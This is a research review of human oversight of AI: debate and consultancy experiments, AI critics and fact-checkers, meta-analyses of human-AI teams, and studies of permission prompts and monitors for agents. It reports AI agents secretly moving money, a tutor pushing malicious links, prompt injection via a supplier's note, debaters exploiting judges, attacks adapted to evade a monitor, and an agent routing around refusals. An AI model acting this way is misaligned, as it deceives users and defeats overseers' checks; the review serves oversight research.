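In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported a much more hopeful result. People who talked to an AI model answered difficult questions, both exam-style factual ones and ones about long texts, more accurately than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues thought people might have succeeded by cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts.

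Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on the factual questions, people typed an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. In a replication by the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model said.

This simple strategy can beat both the person and the AI without anyone detecting a single bad argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and accepts the AI's answer on the rest, and the AI is right with probability *p* whether or not she knows the answer. Her accuracy is

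*k* + (1 − *k*)*p*

which beats the AI by *k*(1 − *p*). If she knows 30% of the answers and the AI is right 75% of the time, she scores 82.5%. If the AI improves to 95%, her advantage shrinks from 7.5 points to 1.5. On the questions she can't answer herself, which are the ones where she most needs help, she catches none of its mistakes.

The reanalysis supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. People probably talk longer when a question is hard, which would produce the same pattern even if the conversations helped. Conversation length was also unrelated to accuracy on the questions about long texts, where people using the model had done better too. Still, the possibility is serious enough that oversight experiments should use questions participants can't already answer, as Recchia and colleagues tried to do.

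### How the comparison changes the verdict

Recchia and colleagues' first experiment can support different conclusions depending on the comparison. People were about 15 points more accurate after talking to the AI than in their own first answers, but 4 points less accurate than if they had always accepted the AI's answer. People who had read both arguments were not clearly more or less accurate overall than those who hadn't. Each comparison is legitimate, but a reader who saw only one could be misled.

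The debate experiments depend on the comparison just as much. Rahman and colleagues report their consultancy results in enough detail to show how. By my count from their table, judges ended up right in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If people responded in the same way to a consultant that was right with probability *p*, their accuracy would be

0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*)

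With *p* near one half, this gives roughly the 60% that Rahman and colleagues observed. It reaches debate's 70% when *p* is also about 70%. If the consultant had been right more often than that, consultancy would have been the better method, even with the same debates. This estimate is rough, because an AI that chose its own side might argue differently, and people might learn to trust a more reliable adviser more.

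The deference baseline looks very hard to beat in Carro and colleagues' experiments. They don't report how accurate the debating model was by itself, but the five commercial AI models they used as judges were right between 84% and 93% of the time before seeing any debate. A person who copied any of these models would have done far better than the human judges did after a debate, and better than the groups of three with weighted votes.

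Recchia and colleagues say they know of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model. This gap is important because a developer considering debate could instead show people the AI's own answer and its reasons, which would be cheaper.

### The case for debate

However, the deference baseline assumes that the AI is giving its best answer, and people want oversight partly because it might not be. If an AI answered 99 ordinary questions correctly and lied about the hundredth, someone who always accepted its answers would be right 99% of the time but would never catch the lie. Consultancy with assigned answers is closer to that situation because it includes a capable AI arguing for a false answer. When an AI might be lying, the finding that debate stops people from giving up right answers matters much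 more than average accuracy on trivia would suggest.

Whether people should defer to an AI also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people who talked to the AI rejected about 103 of its right answers and corrected 72 of its wrong ones, so they would have been more accurate if they had always accepted its answers. But suppose each answer were a proposed action, and accepting a bad one did more than about one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a good one. Then the conversations would have been worth having, leaving aside the time they took. The ratio could easily be much higher for an agent that can delete a company's files.

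Elasky and colleagues tested whether a second AI helps a weaker AI judge decide if a solution to a coding or logic problem is correct. One AI proposed the solution, and the second agreed or disagreed with it. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, a tougher comparison than assigned consultancy, in five pairings of stronger and weaker models. Debate clearly improved the judge's performance in three pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. It made no significant difference in the other two.

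In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly treated the critic's disagreement as an opinion to consider. Where debate worked, the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

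Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and none of the judges were human. Carro and colleagues' results give good reason not to assume that people and AI judges behave alike. With no belief about the subject written into its instructions, GPT-5.2 became significantly more accurate after debates, while the accuracy of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%. For people, the first of Elasky and colleagues' conditions seems easy to meet, since AI critics already know more than most judges about many subjects. The second may be harder, since the people in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment had about 20 minutes per question to check the AI's claims and still became more confident in its wrong answers.

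Debate's supporters can fairly reply that these experiments leave out training, although debate was originally proposed as a training method. Carro and colleagues used off-the-shelf models that had not been trained to debate in front of a judge. Such training might teach a model to expose an opponent's errors, or to avoid claims that an opponent could expose. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton and colleagues trained models with an AI judge that they had weakened by stopping it from reasoning at length. The judge stayed more reliable when a critic replied to the first speaker, and more reliable still when the first speaker could answer back. With a normal judge, letting the first speaker answer back made no difference in preliminary tests. These results fit the hope that debate helps most when the judge is weak, although Kenton and colleagues call the evidence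 tentative.

Training could also make debaters better at fooling the judge. Carro and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which training on debates made an AI's answers to mathematics problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Human judges have different weaknesses from AI judges, so it is hard to predict from these results whether trained debaters would make people more or less accurate.

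## Do AI critics, fact-checkers and suggestions make human raters more accurate?

AI critics, fact-checkers and suggested answers usually make people more accurate than they are alone, but seldom more accurate than the AI. The clearest exception is a fact-checking experiment in which people judged only the cases where the AI was least confident.

### Critics for code reviewers

In 2024, OpenAI was training its chatbot partly on ratings from paid contractors, who could easily miss bugs in the code it wrote. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out such bugs. To test it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code the chatbot had written and described each one. OpenAI asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, so the bugs were unusually hard for AI to find.

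The human reviewers typically had five years' experience with Python, the language of the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each piece. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people working alone made fewer comments, and partly because some didn't know the software libraries the code used.

Some reviewers worked with CriticGPT, starting from its comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. These joint reviews were more thorough than those people wrote alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than the reviews people wrote alone. The reviewers therefore seem to have helped mostly by removing false alarms, which is useful if each one would take up a programmer's time.

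Another test used answers that a contractor had already rated as flawless. When CriticGPT found a problem in one of these, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6% of "flawless" answers similarly poorly. But the 6% covers flawless-rated answers in general, while the 24% covers only those in which CriticGPT had found a problem. The difference therefore suggests that CriticGPT is good at finding answers worth rechecking, or at persuading contractors, but it doesn't show how much a critique helps someone who would have checked the answer anyway.

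These tests measured the quality of written reviews, not whether reviewers made better decisions about which code to accept. McAleese and colleagues say an ideal test would train one AI model on ratings made with critics and another on ratings made without them, but that this was too expensive.

### Sending people the cases the AI is unsure about

The AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues built at Google DeepMind was also more accurate than the people it was meant to help. They tested both on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct. The AI was right 87.7% of the time. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time without the AI's help, or 80.6% when Jain and colleagues took a majority vote on each sentence.

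Jain and colleagues did better than either by using the AI's confidence to divide the work. They kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62%, and otherwise used people's majority vote. People therefore decided 280 sentences, about one in seven. They were right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the AI. If a share *d* of cases goes to people, and *h* and *a* are the accuracy of people and the AI on those cases, overall accuracy changes by

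*d*(*h* − *a*)

Here the gain is 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 points, which raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Researchers call this complementarity, meaning that people and AI together do better than either alone.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they report the result, which tends to inflate it. A later round of ratings with the same threshold gave 90.3%. This suggests that the result holds with new human ratings, but the round used the same sentences and AI verdicts, so it doesn't show that the threshold would work on new material.

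Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried this approach on a wider range of problems in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including science exams, long stories, web research and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving its user. They left out one source on which the AI was nearly perfect, and tested the method on 952 of the remaining questions. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of these correctly, compared with 49.9% for people's majority votes.

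Dividing the questions by confidence raised accuracy by 0.4 points to 69.3%, which is four more correct answers on 952 questions. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the result is compatible with no benefit.

Even a perfect way of choosing between the AI's answers and people's would have raised accuracy by only about nine points over the AI alone, because the AI was wrong and people were right on just 8.9% of questions. Choosing based on the AI's confidence could not have captured much of that gain, because confidence was a poor guide to whether the AI was right. On the three deception tasks, it predicted this no better than chance (a C-statistic of about 0.5).

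This is unfortunate, because people had the most to add on two of the deception tasks. In one, an AI tutor sometimes tried to get the user to do something unsafe. People were right on 50 of the 60 test conversations and the AI rater on 49, but they made different mistakes. People noticed attempts to talk a user into revealing someone's email address, while the AI rater noticed suspicious links. An organisation could perhaps send each kind of threat to either people or the AI, depending on which handles it better. But Xu and colleagues found this pattern by reading a small number of cases afterwards, and have not tested dividing the work this way.

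In another deception task, people and the AI read records of an agent doing office work and judged whether its behaviour was suspicious. The agent had completed a hidden harmful task in 71 of the 106 records, so answering "yes" every time would have been right 67% of the time. The AI was right 59% of the time, and people were right less often. The labels may partly explain these low scores, because Xu and colleagues counted an agent as innocent if it hadn't completed the harmful task, which could include agents that tried and failed.

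### What should a rater see?

After finding the cases where people did better than the AI, Jain and colleagues tested whether the AI's research could help people further. They divided online raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI fact-checker's output. That output included search results, passages chosen as evidence, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence level. In one version, raters saw two opposing arguments, as in a one-round debate.

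On the 280 difficult sentences, only one of the nine displays made individual raters significantly more accurate. It showed the search results and the selected evidence, without any reasoning or verdict, and raised accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. (One caption in the paper gives the unaided figure as 69.3%, but 67.3% appears in the statistical appendix and fits the breakdown below.)

Xu and colleagues tested two other kinds of help on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. With *top-2 assistance*, people saw the AI's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. With *subtask delegation*, the AI broke the question into parts and people answered the parts it was unsure about. The table shows how accurate individual answers were when the AI's own answer was right and when it was wrong.

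| Help | All cases | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, unaided | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Mixed questions, unaided | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Top-2 assistance | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtask delegation | 26.3% | 35.8% | 20.5% |

(Jain and colleagues don't state the 45%, but it follows from the other figures in its row.)

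Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict led to clear over-reliance. Raters gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. On sentences where the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, these effects nearly cancelled out. Showing only the evidence gave a smaller gain when the AI was right but did no harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence may sometimes have been sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

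The best display probably depends on how reliable the AI is on the cases people see. If raters always responded as they did here, adding the reasoning and verdict would beat showing evidence alone once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays worked better than evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident. A team that tested its displays on all cases, but then sent people only the difficult ones, could easily pick the wrong display.

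The advantage of evidence is less certain than this explanation implies. Its p-value was 0.023, but Jain and colleagues compared nine displays with the unaided group. If none of the nine had an effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one result this strong. Evidence was also significantly better than only two of the other eight displays. When Jain and colleagues repeated the comparison with a bonus for accurate raters, those with evidence scored 72.4% and those without it scored 68.9%. This difference was not significant, but it was in the same direction, so evidence probably helped these raters somewhat.

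Paying for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance. Raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but those who saw the reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Raters also took longer with every display than they did unaided, and those who saw only search results took the longest.

Top-2 assistance gave a larger improvement, from 28.4% to 38.3%, but this was only just above the AI's own score of 37.7%. The improvement was smaller when Xu and colleagues counted majority votes, which were right on 43 of the 122 test questions without the suggestions and 47 with them.

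Most of the benefit came from people adopting correct answers. They adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI's preferred answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, which seems too strong if the term means doing worse than without the tool, because accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong rose from 19.3% to 24.6%. That rise could be due to chance. One of the two suggestions was sometimes right even when the AI's preferred answer was wrong. The suggestions gave people answers they wouldn't have found, but didn't make them noticeably better at catching the AI's mistakes.

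Xu and colleagues also let participants search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. If many in the unaided group did so, the comparison would understate how much the suggestions help someone who has no other tools.

### When the help leaves out the question

With subtask delegation, an AI assistant can undermine oversight before a person has judged anything. GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine parts, answered them all, and asked people for help with any part where its confidence was below 80%. It then combined the answers into a final one. This worked well for some questions, such as research questions that required finding and combining several facts. Majority votes on these were right 55% of the time with delegation and 45% without it, though there were only 20 of them.

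On the deception tasks, the method got all 17 test questions wrong, while majority votes by unaided raters got nine right. These were yes-or-no questions about whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious, so guessing would also have got about half right.

The failure came from how GPT-5-mini divided the questions. In one conversation about gardening, a tutor was trying to get a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini wrote ten subtasks about gardening and none about whether the tutor could be trusted. In another, an agent had secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini wrote 14 subtasks about spreadsheets and payments, answered them all confidently, and left none for a person.

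People therefore had little chance to notice the deception, so these results provide almost no evidence about how well they would have judged it. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the AI to include subtasks about whether the behaviour is suspicious. That would be an easy fix for this fault, but similar omissions would be harder to rule out in general, because a person who sees only the parts an AI selects may have no way of knowing what is missing.

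### Does the help still work after practice?

Jain and colleagues report a highest accuracy of 91.3%. They kept the AI's confident verdicts and, for the other 280 sentences, used majority votes from people who had seen the evidence. The same procedure with unaided people gave 89.3%, so the evidence appears to have added two percentage points.

However, the two sets of ratings came from different rounds of the study, and people from earlier rounds could return for the later one with more practice. The comparison between groups working at the same time had found a six-point benefit for individual raters on the 280 sentences. Those were a seventh of all the sentences, so the benefit is worth about 0.9 points overall. Majority voting might increase that, but practice could also account for much of the rest, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge.

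A third round makes practice a likely explanation. Jain and colleagues drew on the same pool of raters again, with about 470 people in each of four groups working over the same period. Unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Weaker raters dropping out may explain some of this rise, but either way the remaining raters were more accurate as a group.

With these raters, the evidence no longer made a significant difference. The combined system was right 90.3% of the time when its raters worked unaided and 90.5% when they saw the evidence. The fullest display, which included the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered individual raters' accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. For experienced raters, the best estimate of the benefit of evidence is therefore close to zero, even though the 91.3% figure suggests otherwise.

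This makes sense because the AI was right on only 60.5% of the difficult sentences, and people could learn less from its view as they improved. Dividing the work by confidence still helped in every round because people remained more accurate than the AI on those sentences.

Many studies of AI assistance use people who have just learned the task, whereas someone employed to oversee an AI system may do it for months. A tool that helps people in a short trial could stop being useful, or even become harmful, as its users get better at the task, without anyone changing the tool. If the AI improved faster than its users, it could instead become more useful, because its advice would be right about more of the cases they get wrong.

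### How often do people and AI together beat both?

The results so far are fairly typical of a much larger literature. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

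People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a *g* of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). Part of that shortfall may come from how the baseline is chosen. When a person and an AI are about equally good, chance affects which one scores higher in a given experiment, so using the higher score makes the baseline slightly too high.

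The average also combines opposite results. In experiments where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a *g* of 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with a *g* of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When detecting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

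Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. The fact-checking results fit the overall pattern, because people helped when judging the sentences on which they were more accurate than the AI. As AI improves, people will outperform it on fewer tasks. Finding the remaining cases will matter more, and Xu and colleagues' results suggest that it will also become harder.

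The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. They found 420 papers with 1,955 comparisons. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18).

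The pattern is much more convincing because it also appears in a nearly separate body of research. The first figure may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger benefits, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. The second figure shrinks to −0.20 without the most unusual experiments, but stays clearly negative. The researchers checked the agents' work on a sample of 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain.

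Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the newer analysis measured how well the AI did alone, so the other 88% can't show whether people improved on it.

The two analyses had different results for explanations. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference. In the newer one, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as exploratory because the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways.

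Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that explanations help mainly when people later learn whether they were right. They re-examined the 74 papers from 2024 and found that only ten included conditions with such feedback. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). With explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

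It is plausible that feedback helps, since people struggle to learn when to trust an AI if they never find out when it was wrong. But the positive estimate comes from only 24 comparisons, and none of the 74 papers assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave feedback may have had better results for other reasons. Feedback may also be hard to provide in oversight, where someone who approves a harmful action may not hear about the harm for months, if ever.

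## Do warnings, logs and approval prompts help people stop harmful agent actions?

Someone who oversees an AI agent often has to approve or refuse an action in seconds, before anyone knows how it will turn out. Three experiments from 2026 each tested a different way to improve these decisions. Showing users more about what a pending action would lead to helped them refuse harmful actions. Reorganising the same facts into a clearer record of what the agent had done had smaller, less certain effects. Users who wrote their own rules in advance blocked less.

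### Letting users set rules in advance

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant as it handled a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the user's requests, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those requests, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, or reading the user's private messages.

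One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. Another 44 had an AI model that let some actions run and passed the rest on for a decision. The remaining 35 began by setting standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

People who judged every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, compared with 53.9% for people with automated review and 39.6% for people with their own rules. After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer than people who judged every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points fewer than people with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference stayed significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

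People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they made few decisions in advance. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never" for private information, although that setting would have stopped the assistant from reading bank records and messages without blocking anything the user had requested. People approved most of the prompts they received. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group, people had approved 133, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

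People with rules approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% for people who judged every action and 46% for those with automated review. Part of this gap arises because anyone who had chosen "never" wasn't asked. But even counting the actions that rules blocked, 60% of unrequested actions ran. The number of prompts doesn't explain the gap, because people with automated review saw about as many as people with rules (10 against 10.9). Writing a rule may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's data can't show why they approved more.

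The three designs differed in several ways, including when people decided, how broad each decision was, and which actions reached them, so the experiment doesn't show that writing one's own rules is harmful in itself. Yan also recruited 19 of the 35 people in the rules group later, without random assignment. The gaps were slightly larger in the original randomised sample (25 and 19 points), but only 16 people in it had written rules.

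Going beyond a request isn't always harmful. Everyone in the rules group who was asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which most travellers would probably not mind. But some approvals went against what people had told Yan before the task, when asked about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group had answered "never" and later got a prompt for that kind of action. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

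In the automated review, the design closest to a monitor, an AI model referred all seven unrequested actions to people, along with only three of the 11 requested ones (100% sensitivity, 70% precision). People knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request. Yet they blocked slightly fewer unrequested actions than people who had to judge every action. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that perfect detection improved decisions. The review did save people eight prompts and about 22 seconds.

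### Showing what an action would lead to

Some harmful actions look fine by themselves. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so a prompt that shows only this last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

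Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four displays. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What people saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
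| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the summary showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor, but not whether this broke the user's instruction.

Approvals of harmful requests fell by 31 points from the plain prompt to the summary, and about 22 of those points came from giving people more facts. Comparing the summary with the log tests presentation better, because both contained the same facts. After adjustment, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 points lower with the summary than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. With 20 people per display, it remains uncertain how much the summary's presentation helped.

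The benefit of extra facts is much clearer, but the plain prompt was a weak comparison because it left out the user's original instruction, which a real user would have written and might well remember. Hossain and colleagues added the instruction and the log together, so a one-line reminder of the instruction alone might have produced much of the improvement.

People also refused more harmless requests as they saw more information. If 1% of requests were harmful and people behaved as they did here, they would stop about three more harmful actions and about 58 more harmless ones per 1,000 requests with the summary than with the plain prompt. That could be worthwhile if the harmful actions are serious, but many users would find it annoying.

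The summary did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved seven of the 30 harmful requests of this kind whether they saw the summary or the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

### Why the monitor's accuracy can't be added to this result

In the experiment, Hossain and colleagues assumed that the summaries were correct. In practice, a monitor would have to work out each consequence by tracking which files the agent had read, copied and shared. They tested such a monitor separately, with no people involved. It detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%) and raised false alerts on five of 120 harmless cases.

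The monitor also served as an automatic gate that blocked any action it flagged or couldn't assess. For one agent, built on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, the share of attacks that led to a harmful action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks with the gate and 104 without it. A second agent had similar results.

The gate acted on the monitor's verdicts, which the people in the experiment never saw. They saw summaries without the monitor's mistakes, so their results don't show what they would do if a summary were missing or wrong. The monitor's accuracy and the display's helpfulness therefore don't show that combining them would let few harmful actions through.

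The formula from the start of this report, *sh* + (1 − *s*)*m*, gives the share of harmful actions that people stop. This example assumes that the monitor's sensitivity (*s*) is 0.892 and that people stop 75.8% of harmful actions when the summary is correct (*h*), as they did in the experiment. If they stop none of the actions the monitor misses (*m* = 0), they stop 68% in total, which is no better than people did with the log. If they check the log and stop the same share of missed actions as its readers did, the total is 75%. The medical students in the prescribing experiment checked drugs less carefully when the software raised no alert, so *m* could well be low.

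The gate's 5.0% also can't be compared directly with the 24.2% of harmful requests that people approved, because it is a share of all attacks, and in about half of these the agent never proposed anything harmful. Of the 58 harmful actions the agent did propose, six ran, or about 10%. That is still lower than 24%, but the cases were different. When the researchers used attacks adapted to evade the monitor, the number of harmful actions that ran doubled to 12.

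### Better records of what the agent did

Hossain and colleagues used workflows with at most 12 steps, but many agents leave much longer records. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the records of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent from Microsoft. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

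In the first study, people used the agent's normal record, which lists its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated it, and only three of the people affected noticed.

The second study tried three shorter summaries of the record. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of what a correct answer required. The summaries were tested on different tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's procedure looked reasonable.

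For the final study, the researchers built an interface around the checklist. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the assumptions the agent had made, and linked each item to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new people each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They used the normal record for four answers and the new interface for the other four.

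People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface (77.1%) and 35 of 48 with the normal record (72.9%), which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't consider a meaningful improvement. Their figures imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the two extra correct judgments came from rejecting fewer right answers.

When people caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the normal record. When they missed one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 without it. Both effects are uncertain because the study had so few people. The change in time was −0.65 standard deviations (95% interval −1.54 to 0.12), and the change in confidence was 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88).

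The rise in false confidence is plausible because the researchers wrote the checklist's entries by hand, following the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. Hossain and colleagues tested summaries drawn from recorded events, and people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with those summaries than with the log. The source of the information may matter, but the tasks also differed, since people checked finished answers in one experiment and decided whether to allow an action in the other.

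### What approval rates leave out

Most of the non-experimental evidence is about coding agents. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the commands were harmful.

Anthropic reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they are willing to say no. But the fact that they reject plans more often than commands isn't strong evidence that they neglect the commands. A plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does, and they may want to change a plan that isn't dangerous.

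Approval rates also leave out actions that never produce a prompt. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed. The Decoder reports that new users automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and that people give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience. They may have learned that it is reliable or grown tired of the prompts, and usage data alone can't show which.

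### How often do people refuse a dangerous command?

Researchers can measure how often people catch harmful commands by planting commands they know are harmful among ordinary ones. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to use Claude Code in a test environment. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what was being measured.

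Testers refused 13.6% of the 1,053 commands, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone.

People working on their own projects might do better, because the testers had no files of their own to lose and less reason to notice when an action departed from what they wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its earlier tests, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Users know what they agreed to, so they could in principle catch these mistakes.

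The test also doesn't show whether the classifier's warnings would help a person decide, because no tester saw them. It compares people with a classifier that might replace them, which was the choice Anthropic faced when it set its default.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence so far of *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to prompts as they see more of them. But testers who met the dangerous command after 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for example by clicking through prompts faster. Fatigue within a session can't be the main problem, since testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even near the start, though they may have already formed the habit of approving prompts in earlier work.

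Anthropic also used an AI model to grade the harm in real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own settings, so those who approved manually may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. If the safety system flags harmless sessions more readily when the classifier is on, the classifier will look better than it is.

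### What users say, and what goes wrong

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

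The survey respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and people probably overstate how carefully they read. The survey is more useful for showing when they try to pay attention. About three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If that is accurate, an average approval rate hides large differences between routine and risky commands. However, most testers in Anthropic's test approved planted commands that were clearly dangerous.

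Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may click "allow" out of habit, tiredness or pressure to finish. A system that learns from past approvals which actions to allow automatically could therefore permanently allow actions that the user approved without paying attention.

People can't always tell whether an agent has respected their refusals either. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach included anything he had refused.

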